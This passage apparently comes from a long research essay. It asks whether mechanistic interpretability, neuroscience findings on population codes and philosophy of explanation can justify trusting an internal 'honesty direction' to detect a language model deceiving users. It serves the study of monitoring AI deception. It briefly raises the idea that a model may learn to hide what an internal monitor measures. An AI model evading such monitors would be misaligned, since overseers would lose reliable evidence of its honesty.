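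Redwood Research tried this on the two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences, probably the most familiar circuit in the field. In a small model with two attention layers, the standard description of the circuit recovered only 35% of performance on text where such copying is often useful. The team then revised the description so that the circuit compared three consecutive tokens instead of one and included other routes for information, which raised the figure to 86%. In a model that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial descriptions recovered 88% and 84%, but a more specific one that combined them recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it can fail in more ways.

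Buck Shlegeris, who helped write both this work and the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, later wrote in a sceptical review that causal scrubbing gave mediocre results for the indirect-object circuit, and that no one had ever produced a very faithful explanation of what happens in a model larger than a toy. These results helped persuade the team to leave interpretability research. One reply pointed out that the method had worked reasonably well on many tiny models, and that the explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up.

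Gao and colleagues say that the newer circuits are also "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", and that even causal scrubbing's rule for irrelevant components was much harder to satisfy than freezing nodes at their averages. Gao's essay says that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest metrics researchers can devise. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to make measurable progress. That is a reasonable view of a young science, but a company that wants to release a model now can rely only on explanations that pass the weaker tests.

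An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong, because the method can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If every honest conversation in the company's data also looked like a test, the explanation "this component detects honesty" would pass even if the component actually detected tests. So circuit analysis also needs examples that separate the competing explanations, which weakens Gao's claim that it can succeed where behavioural tests fail. The advantage of circuit analysis is that it may show researchers which examples to look for.

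### From explanation to proof

If researchers understood a model well enough, they could prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 tiny models that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

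The models have a single attention head. It gives each integer about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, so most of the attention goes to the largest, which the head then copies to the output. Gross and colleagues used this understanding to avoid checking every case in their proofs. For example, they showed that if a model gets a certain set of simpler sequences right, each with at most three distinct numbers, it must also get the original sequence right. Where a proof did not use an exact account of some part of the model, they assumed that part behaved in the worst possible way.

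| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the estimate | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using part of the explanation reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the whole explanation reduced the computation by another factor of 16, but made the guarantee much weaker because the explanation is only approximately right. For proofs of the same length, the guarantees were stronger for models whose attention matched the explanation more closely. The strength of the guarantee can therefore measure how good an explanation is.

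Because a proof of this kind covers inputs that nobody has tested, it is the most that circuit-level understanding could offer to assurance. But it guarantees only average accuracy, and a guarantee of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases would require a guaranteed accuracy above 99.999%.

Larger models take much more computation to verify. Checking every input takes about 80 times as much computation if the task has five numbers instead of four. The computation for the proof in the second row grows with the cube of the vocabulary, so going from 64 tokens to 50,000, which is realistic for a language model, would multiply it by nearly 500 million.

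The other is that small errors compound. Suppose an explanation is off by at most 0.01 at each layer, and each layer can at most double the error it receives. After ten layers the worst-case error is 10.23, even if the actual error stays tiny because the individual errors mostly cancel. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can explain why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation.

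A crosscoder is a network that rewrites the activations of many layers at once as a combination of a few learned features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, so that nobody has to write one by hand for each model and task. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the recipe gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

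Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) aimed for a more modest guarantee in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used neural network verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the full model, within a set tolerance, on every input in a small region around chosen examples. They did this for image models small enough for the software to handle. Circuits they found by the usual method of sampling inputs stopped matching the model after tiny changes to the input.

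### What current circuits leave out

Researchers usually study large models by building a replacement that is easier to interpret. Anthropic's attribution graphs are the best-known example of this approach. To make one, researchers train a network whose features reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers, then graph how much each feature contributed to later ones on a particular prompt. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

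Unlike the sparse models, attribution graphs work on commercial models and on many kinds of behaviour. But Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao and colleagues note that the graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The general connections between features are also noisy, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt. A graph for one question about Dallas is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle other questions.

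Researchers have identified only a fraction of the features in models. Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. At the time of writing, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

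A replacement is also inexact. In the 2026 crosscoder experiments, replacing the original activations with reconstructed ones preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's predictions, but only 13% of the last layer's. That crosscoder was small, and a larger one would presumably do better. Still, a circuit built on a replacement omits any computation the replacement fails to reproduce, and a safety problem could be in the omitted part.

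Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a replacement's features stay the same when someone rewords the input. In one example, an inspector sees features about growing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording the strongest features are about workplace culture. When they replaced one word with a synonym, roughly 11 of the 20 strongest features stayed among the 20 strongest in a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, and 17 or 18 did in one for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 did for GPT-2 and 14 for Gemma.

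The replacement may not have caused all of this. GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed after 21% of the single-word substitutions, so its computation was probably changing too. Ladner and Althoff also retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at one layer to stay close to the model on altered inputs, which reduced their upper bound on the error by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

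Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler population-level tools. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that classifiers using autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A developer who wants a detector therefore has little reason to start with a sparse autoencoder. Circuits may still be useful for explaining a computation, which is a different task from detecting a property.

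Self-repair is a problem for any method that relies on ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the right name, backup heads that do not normally copy it began to do so. An engineer who deleted one component, saw no change and concluded that it was irrelevant could easily be wrong. Wang and colleagues also found heads that lower the correct answer's score. A circuit that omits these heads can look more accurate than it is, because it performs well on the inputs where they do harm.

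Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that takes two binary inputs, a and b. Its six components compute b, a, a, a⊕b, a⊕b and b⊕b, where x⊕y is 1 if x and y differ and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six results with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always b.

The first component alone gives b, so it is a perfect circuit for this network. The second and fourth components together give a⊕(a⊕b), which is also b, and both are needed. These two circuits share no components and describe different procedures, yet both match the network on every input. The smaller circuit also omits a component that the network depends on, since deleting the second component from the full network changes its output to a⊕b.

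Published circuits can also contain more than they need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* statistically tests six circuits from earlier research. It reports that, for two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

A commenter on Gao's essay argued, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, that an AI system contains too much detail for any person to understand fully. Answering one question at a time does not solve this problem, because being fully certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would change it. The commenter had once hoped that less certain arguments about mechanisms would still be much more reliable than simpler methods, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer.

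This objection matters a great deal for the company because it claims that something almost never happens. A circuit can show one way the model's representation of honesty affects its answers. To rule out other ways the model could produce a misleading answer, the engineers would need to account for everything else that could affect the answer, which is much harder.

The same commenter still wanted much of this research to continue, partly because it is more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. Another commenter argued that when developers rely on an internal signal, they give a model an incentive to hide what the signal measures. Understanding the mechanism, the commenter thought, might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause. Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible but defends the attempt because the benefit would be large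 if it succeeds. That may justify funding the research, but it is not evidence about the model the company wants to release.

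## What the population-coding debate in neuroscience shows

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether to explain thought by individual neurons and their connections or by the joint activity of many neurons. Zou and colleagues took the second side when they compared their method to the Hopfieldian view. Information that many neurons carry jointly is called a population code. The experiments behind this debate are useful here because several use the same tools as the company's engineers. Both groups of researchers find directions in a space of activity and examine what depends on them.

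### Two views of what explains thought

The Sherringtonian view takes its name from Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing the nerve cells that link a sensation to a movement. Sherringtonians expect to explain thought the same way, with each neuron transforming the signals it receives and passing the result along specific connections. Suppose a monkey has to judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. On this account, neurons in one area respond to the motion, neurons in a second area add up those responses over time, and the monkey moves its eyes when the total reaches a threshold.

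The Hopfieldian view takes its name from John Hopfield, who showed in 1982 that a network of simple units can store memories as stable patterns across the whole network. The firing rates of 100 neurons at one moment define a point in a 100-dimensional space, just as an activation does in a language model. Hopfieldians describe thinking as movement through such spaces or transformation from one to another. They point out that in the dots task, many neurons in the second area do not individually add up evidence, but researchers can see the running total when they combine the neurons' activity.

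Hopfieldians and Sherringtonians both accept that single neurons and populations matter, but they disagree about which comes first in an explanation. If a ball breaks a window, the main explanation is that the ball was fast and hard and the glass was brittle. Hopfieldians call facts like these first-level explainers. The molecular structure of the glass is a second-level explainer, because it explains the brittleness. For thought, Hopfieldians put the properties of population spaces at the first level and neurons and their wiring at the second. Sherringtonians put neurons and wiring first.

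Circuits are still necessary even if they rank second. Connections give a population space its shape, just as molecular structure makes glass brittle. The ranking also depends on the question. The ball and the brittleness of the glass are enough to explain why a particular window broke, but a builder who has to promise that a window will survive an untested impact needs to know more about the glass.

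Hopfieldians argue that circuits alone cannot explain thought. The same hand movement can be a greeting or a call for help, and a reflex-like account would need a separate circuit for each pairing of meaning and movement. They also argue that their view covers more systems, since any circuit can be described as moving through a space of activity, while some systems may have no useful neuron-by-neuron description. This second argument is less helpful for assurance, because a type of description that fits every system rules out little about any particular one.

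### Mixed selectivity and errors

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for planning and decisions, respond to combinations of things. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It is useful, although it looked like disorder for a long time.

Suppose an animal should respond when exactly one of two features, a and b, is present. One neuron fires at rate 1 for a, and another fires at rate 1 for b. A later neuron that compares a weighted sum of these rates with a threshold t cannot do this task. Each weight must exceed t for either feature alone to trigger a response, and t must be at least zero for the neuron to stay silent when neither is present. The sum of the two weights must then also exceed t, so the neuron responds when both features are present.

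A third neuron that fires only when both features are present solves the problem. The sum a + b − 2ab is 0 when neither or both are present and 1 when exactly one is. The third neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity because its response is not a sum of separate responses to a and b. It also raises the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent coordinates needed to locate all the points) from two to three.

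Neuroscientists tested this idea on recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. They then had to either recognise or recall the sequence. The two objects and the type of test gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

The researchers added noise to the data so that no neuron's average response distinguished, for example, recognition from recall. A linear classifier using the whole population's responses could still tell them apart later in the trial, when the monkeys had more to remember. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to warn interpretability researchers that looking at single units can miss a network's organisation.

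To measure dimensionality, the researchers counted how many of the 2²⁴ ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn. The base-2 logarithm of that count estimates the number of dimensions. The recorded activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, or about 16.8 million groupings, but only after the researchers added artificial neurons with the same statistics as the real ones. Simulated neurons that each responded to one feature gave fewer than 8 dimensions, or under 256 groupings.

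In the recall test, which had 12 conditions, the dimensionality was close to 12 when the monkeys answered correctly and significantly lower when they made mistakes. The nonlinear mixing caused the difference. Hopfieldians consider this one of their best examples because dimensionality is a property of the population, not of any single neuron.

On error trials in this experiment, a classifier could identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. Someone monitoring only object identity would have seen nothing wrong just before the monkey answered incorrectly. The company could miss a failure in the same way, because an honesty score could stay high if it measures the information the model represents and the failure occurs in how the model uses that information.

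The link between dimensionality and errors is correlational, because nobody lowered the dimensionality to see whether errors followed. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) provides some support for the link. It reports that when mice had to combine two cues to choose a turn, each cell in one brain area carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials. But higher dimensionality does not always mean better performance. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), which covers 376 neurons from two macaques, dimensionality fell as the animals learned a single task.

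### How a network selects the relevant signal

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied how the brain uses one signal and ignores another. Two monkeys watched moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 groups of neurons that the electrodes could not separate.

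Most neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the coming choice. Mante and colleagues therefore reduced the population's activity to its 12 main patterns of variation and used regression to find a direction for each of the four variables. Researchers use a similar method to look for an honesty direction in AI models.

The irrelevant signal reached the prefrontal cortex almost as strongly as the relevant one, contrary to the standard theory that the brain filters it out beforehand. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed the population's activity further along the motion direction than moderate motion it was supposed to judge, yet had almost no effect on the choice. This held for motion in both monkeys and for colour in one, while the other monkey's colour results were unclear.

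To find a mechanism that could do this, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on a similar task. Its units feed back to one another, so its activity keeps changing after an input. Without input, the activity settles on a line that runs from one choice to the other. A burst of motion or colour pushes it off the line, and it settles back, often at a different point. A second direction, the selection vector, determines where it settles. The cue changes the selection vector but hardly changes the line.

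In a two-dimensional example, two numbers describe the network's state, first its position along the choice line and then its distance from that line. Motion pushes the network by (1, 1) and colour by (1, −1). The selection vector is (1, 1) when the cue asks about motion and (1, −1) when it asks about colour. The final position along the line is the dot product of the push and the selection vector.

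| Input | Position along the line at first | Final position, cue asks about motion | Final position, cue asks about colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion, (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour, (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

At first, both inputs move the network equally far towards a choice. The network then doubles the effect of the relevant input and cancels the effect of the irrelevant one. So someone who measured the activity along the choice direction right after the input could not tell which input would affect the decision. The trained network behaved the same way.

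This is strong evidence that populations can be the right level for an explanation, because neither the line nor the selection vector is a property of any single unit. But Mante and colleagues found the selection vector by analysing the equations of a network in which they knew every connection, and they could not do the same analysis for the monkeys.

In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models directly to the monkeys' population activity and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. The cue could change how prefrontal neurons affect one another, or it could slightly change the inputs they receive. The population data did not settle which mechanism the brain uses, and mechanisms that match on every recorded trial may differ on a new kind of trial.

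The directions may not stay fixed either. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (2020), Aoi, Mante and Pillow found that the representations change during a decision. Evidence first accumulates in a roughly straight line, and then the neural activity begins to rotate.

### Learning inside and outside the usual patterns

Some of the best causal evidence for the population view comes from *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014). Two monkeys moved a cursor on a screen with a brain-computer interface, which converted activity from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex directly into cursor movement. The researchers therefore knew exactly which signals controlled the cursor and could change the rule that turned those signals into movement.

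The activity of different neurons tends to rise and fall together, so it stays close to a space with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, which neuroscientists call a neural manifold. Sadtler and colleagues estimated a flat, 10-dimensional manifold at the start of each day, then let the monkeys use an easy rule for a few hundred trials before switching to one of two kinds of new rule.

Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate. Their activity can be (1, 1) or (5, 5) but not (5, 1), so the manifold is a line. If high rates used to move the cursor right, a new rule could make them move it left. This rule stays inside the manifold, because the monkey can follow it by using familiar patterns for new purposes. A rule that moves the cursor according to the difference between the two rates lies outside the manifold, because the monkey would have to make the neurons fire at different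 rates.

Both kinds of rule change made the monkeys worse at first. They generally regained good control in the 42 sessions with rules inside the manifold, but not in the 54 sessions with rules outside it. When the original rule returned, the monkeys were briefly clumsy only after sessions with rules inside the manifold, a normal sign that they had learned something else. Sadtler and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the difference, including that the rules outside the manifold were harder to begin with or needed larger changes in individual neurons.

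The manifold predicted what the monkeys could learn, so it was more than a convenient summary. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in a simulated network, where changes outside the manifold disrupted performance but changes inside it did not.

Sadtler and colleagues think the manifold probably reflects constraints from the underlying circuitry, which fits the idea that circuits are second-level explainers. They limit their conclusion to learning over a few hours and suggest that the manifold might expand or turn with several days of practice. A real population-level regularity can therefore stop holding once the circuit changes.

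### Evidence that populations leave something out

Some single neurons have surprisingly clear roles. A grid cell, for example, fires when an animal is at any of a set of places that form a regular grid, and it appears to help the animal keep track of its position. Such cells are hard to reconcile with the view that only populations represent things.

Hopfieldians reply that grid cells are a product of the population. Artificial networks trained to track their own position develop similar units, apparently because a population that solves the problem efficiently will contain such units. This is a plausible account of where grid cells come from, but it leaves open what would happen to navigation if they stopped working.

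Other experiments changed the activity of one neuron at a time. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, stimulated single cells in the touch area of the cortex and checked whether animals reported feeling something. On average, stimulation induced a response in 5% of trials, but the effect varied greatly between cells. It was weak for cells that appeared to excite others, and stronger but less consistent for cells that appeared to inhibit them. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, concluded that inhibitory cells and certain deep-layer cells have disproportionate weight in detecting touch.

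Hopfieldians reply that one neuron can affect behaviour by shifting the activity of the whole population, and that some neurons will shift it more than others. This keeps populations at the first level of explanation, but the few neurons with unusual influence cannot be identified from a description that leaves out which neurons are which. That matters for safety. An effect on 5% of trials contributes little to a theory of touch, but a safety engineer would want to know about any component that could change behaviour that often.

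In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a system that people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from early home computers, while it ran three video games. They knew every connection and could record every transistor. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. Transistors perform simple operations that any program can use, so a careless researcher would be wrong to conclude from this result that those transistors were specialised for that game. Jonas and Kording also looked for low-dimensional patterns across all the transistors and found some that followed signals such as the chip's clock, but these patterns did not explain how the processor works.

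Critics of both views can therefore use this experiment. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, cites it against attempts to explain a system from its components. Parker also thinks the comparison between cells and integrated circuits is too simple, because cells are much less orderly. One could reply that a method that fails on a chip might therefore still work on a brain, though Parker does not make this argument. Another reply is that engineers do understand the chip, through intermediate parts such as logic gates and registers. Standard methods failed to find those parts even with complete data, but this does not show that a mechanistic explanation was impossible.

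### Joining the two levels

Some neuroscientists try to find the connections between neurons that produce a population pattern. In a 2023 review, Christopher Langdon, Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel argued that researchers need to study both the patterns and the connections to test theories of neural computation causally. One of their main examples is the fly's sense of direction. The neurons that track where the fly is heading form a ring in its brain, and their activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, so the population pattern and the wiring have the same shape.

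Most systems are less tidy, but simple mathematics shows how connections can produce a direction. If the connection from unit j to unit i has strength mᵢnⱼ, and r is the list of the units' current activity, then unit i receives the input mᵢ(n·r) from the network, and the network as a whole receives (n·r)m. However many units the network has, this input depends only on the activity along the direction n and always lies along the direction m. With m = (2, 1), n = (1, 1) and r = (3, 1), for example, n·r is 4 and the input is (8, 4).

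Mathematicians call such connections low-rank. In the two-dimensional example above, m is the choice line and n is the selection vector. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) uses such networks to study how a cue selects between inputs. The distinction between n and m may also help explain why the best direction for reading a property from a language model can be a poor one for steering it. A probe finds a direction along which activity differs, but later computation may use another.

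Researchers cannot assume that a simple pattern of neural activity comes from a simple circuit. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (2021) suggests that low-dimensional activity may come from structured connections, or may appear because most experiments use simple tasks. The company's honesty direction could similarly reflect the narrow set of prompts its engineers used to find it, rather than the model's structure.

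Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that shows what knowledge of the parts can add to a population-level description. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex hold the plan. The activity pattern quickly returned after researchers briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it had not returned by the end of the waiting period. Each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Knowing this organisation tells us when the pattern will fail, whereas someone who saw only the recovery in the first test might call the pattern robust.

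### What carries over to language models

Neuroscientists are debating what explains cognition, while the company needs to know what its assistant will do. An explanation of how monkeys choose can be excellent even if it doesn't account for an odd response that occurs once in 100,000 trials, but the company's claim is about such exceptions. The evidence that populations can be first-level explainers gives the engineers a good reason to look for honesty in directions, but it does not show that the score will drop whenever the model deceives someone.

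Hopfieldians would also find a single honesty direction incomplete, because they expect an explanation to cover how a system transforms its representations as well as what it represents. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of thinking to deception in AI by asking how a model represents the true state of the world, how it represents an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to determine its output. The company's engineers have at most part of an answer to the first two questions.

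Language models are much easier to study than brains. Mante and colleagues recorded most of their neurons in separate sessions and had to combine the recordings afterwards. An engineer can record every activation in a model, run the same input again, change one number and compare the results. One practical reason for preferring population-level descriptions of a brain is that population patterns look much the same whichever neurons the electrodes happen to reach. That reason doesn't apply to a model, because engineers don't need to sample its activations.

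The microprocessor experiment showed that complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding of it. Similarly, researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

Biological neurons also differ from the units in artificial networks. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, argues that one biological neuron can compute about as much as an entire artificial network from the 1990s, while an artificial unit does little more than add up its inputs and apply a simple function. The effects of stimulating one neuron are therefore weak evidence about the importance of one unit in a language model. Engineers have to test directly whether a model contains small components with a large influence.

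The manifold experiment showed only that monkeys struggle to produce unfamiliar patterns of neural activity within a few hours. The company can't assume that its model's activations will stay within the space its tests covered, because further training can change the model's weights and users can send it text unlike anything in the tests. Methods that keep only the largest patterns of variation may also discard smaller ones that matter.

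The lessons that apply best to AI are about how to draw conclusions from evidence. In human vision, according to Hu and colleagues, researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one area disrupts singing immediately, but birds recover their song after the area is permanently destroyed. Similarly, a probe can decode information that a language model doesn't use, and the disruption caused by an ablation may not show that the ablated component is necessary for the behaviour.

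Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of level as a hypothesis and testing it against the levels above and below. They do not conclude that circuits are always the better level, and they point to work in which a model's overall procedure stayed fairly stable during training while the components carrying it out changed. In such a case, a description of individual components could go out of date sooner than a more abstract one. For the company, testing its choice of level would mean changing the honesty value while holding the input fixed, predicting which later activations should and should not change, and checking both predictions.

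## When a higher-level description explains and when it only correlates

Philosophers of science have long argued about when a higher-level description can explain something without the details beneath it. Their debate has produced a condition that the company with the honesty direction can test. If the condition holds, the company can base an argument on the honesty score and ignore the rest of the activation. If it fails, the score may still predict the model's answers, but only until the circumstances that made it a good predictor change.

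### Why details sometimes stop mattering

In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch high. A rigid square peg with 15/16-inch sides passes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains this, since the peg's diagonal is about 1.33 inches, too long for the round hole. In principle, a physicist could predict the same result by calculating the motion of every atom in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this would be a much worse explanation, because it would obscure the few facts that matter and apply only to that peg and that board. The geometric explanation also covers pegs made of other rigid materials.

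Stephen Yablo developed a similar idea about causes in 1992. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson one, so "scarlet" is too specific a description of the cause. "Coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle. "Red" captures what made the difference without adding irrelevant detail. Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect.

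Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, adds the idea of conditional irrelevance, which Woodward considers central to how far higher-level explanations can stand alone. Suppose that Y is the detailed state of a system, X is a higher-level variable that anyone could calculate from Y, so that X = f(Y), and E is the effect. Write do(Y = y) for setting Y to the value y from outside, as opposed to just observing that value. The details of Y are irrelevant to E, given X, if three things are true:

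1. Some changes to Y change the probability of E.
2. Some changes to X change the probability of E.
3. P(E | do(Y = y)) = P(E | do(Y = y′)) whenever f(y) = f(y′).

The third line is the hardest to satisfy because it requires any two detailed states with the same higher-level value to have the same effect. In Putnam's example, every arrangement of atoms that makes a rigid square peg of that size has the same effect on which hole the peg fits. The positions of the atoms still matter, because someone could rearrange them into a round peg.

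*Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, points out that a higher-level variable may make some lower-level details irrelevant while leaving others relevant. Whether a variable explains also depends on the effect in question. For example, a peg's shape determines which hole it fits, but not whether it will float.

In the company's case, Y is the model's activation, X is the honesty score, and E is the model misleading a customer. The engineers know that the score and the behaviour were correlated in their tests. This is much weaker than conditional irrelevance, which requires any two activations with the same honesty score to be equally likely to lead to a misleading answer, however much they differ in other ways.

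Philosophers disagree about whether such criteria pick out the right level. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that Woodward's earlier criteria lead to explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost vacuous. "Something happened that makes this pigeon peck" illustrates the second problem. It fits the pecking perfectly, and no further detail would change the prediction, but it explains nothing. Similarly, "the model entered a state that makes it deceive people" would satisfy the condition but be useless to engineers, who need a higher-level variable that they can measure without already knowing whether the model deceived anyone.

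### What mechanists ask for

In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto a mechanism. At least some of its variables must correspond to parts of the system, or to their activities and organization, and the relationships between the variables must correspond to causal relationships between those parts. They would not call a model that fails this test an explanation, even if it describes and predicts the phenomenon well.

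One of Kaplan and Craver's examples was an equation for finger movements. If people wag their two index fingers alternately and speed up, at some point they slip into a symmetrical movement. The equation predicts the switch, but its main variable is the timing of one finger relative to the other, which is neither a part of the nervous system nor something a part does. Kaplan and Craver would probably not count the company's honesty score as an explanation either until someone showed what it corresponds to inside the model.

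Mazviita Chirimuuta defended explanations without such a mapping in 2014. One example was normalization, which divides a neuron's input by the combined activity of a group of neurons. Suppose a neuron's response is its input divided by the sum of 10 and the group's total. An input of 10 and a total of 40 give 10/50, or 0.20. If a brighter scene doubles both, the result is 20/90, or about 0.22, so the response mostly reflects the neuron's input relative to the others. Neuroscientists find this calculation in many brain areas and species, and different biological mechanisms can carry it out. Chirimuuta argued that neurons behave this way partly because normalization is useful for coding information efficiently, and that adding the biological details of any one case would not improve that explanation.

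This is a good argument about why a type of computation is common, but the company wants to know what one particular model will do, and that could depend heavily on the model's details.

Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that critics had misread them as saying that more detail always improves an explanation. They meant more relevant detail, where relevance depends on the exact contrast being explained, such as why a pigeon pecked instead of doing nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that researchers have legitimate practical reasons to leave things out. The entry calls the issues complex and contested and leaves open what an "ideal" explanation would be.

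This reply brings the two sides much closer together on assurance. If a detail makes no difference to the effect once the higher-level variable is set, Woodward would leave it out, and Craver and Kaplan would have little reason to call it relevant. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which details do make a difference, a factual question whose answer can vary by system and effect.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also reject the idea that only the lowest level is mechanistic. Someone who studies brain circuits treats a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while someone who studies ion channels treats it as a mechanism with its own parts. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene on the network for a given purpose. On this view, a direction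 could be one of the parts in a mechanistic explanation, provided someone shows what it does in the model.

*Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) uses a common measure of explanatory power, by which one generalization explains more than another if we can use it to answer a wider range of questions about what would happen if things were different. We can usually answer more of these questions with a circuit than with a direction. The company only needs answers to the questions its claim covers, but these include what the model would do in situations its engineers have never tried.

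### Two ways to reach the same total

Spirtes and Scheines (2004) show in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* how a higher-level variable can mislead. In their hypothetical example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers believe that high total cholesterol is the cause. LDL and HDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high.

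| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

If a patient has low HDL and low LDL, a drug that raises either one would move total cholesterol from low to medium. Raising HDL would cut the patient's risk from 40% to 10%, while raising LDL would double it to 80%. The effect of raising total cholesterol to medium therefore depends on which type the doctor raises. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous.

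The problem would not show up in ordinary data. In their example, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL. About 61% of people with a medium total then have heart disease, compared with 48% of the whole population. A medium total is therefore a warning sign in that population, but it would predict heart disease very poorly in patients who had reached it by taking the first drug.

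An experiment would not necessarily reveal the problem either. A randomized trial of the first drug would find a risk of 10% at a medium total, but Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on how the drug changed the total. Most steering experiments resemble a trial of one drug, because they raise a score in one way and report what happened.

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease is 10% at a low total, 30% at a medium one and 80% at a high one, whichever kind of cholesterol is responsible. The total is now all a doctor needs to know about cholesterol to judge that risk. It still isn't enough for a different illness, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. A direction could similarly summarise one behaviour adequately and another poorly, so engineers have to check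 it separately for each behaviour they make a claim about.

The total works in the second version only because two of the risks are exactly equal. A standard assumption in causal inference rules out such coincidences, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax it to allow for them. So unless something about a system makes the details irrelevant, we should expect them to matter at least a little.

### The same problem with directions

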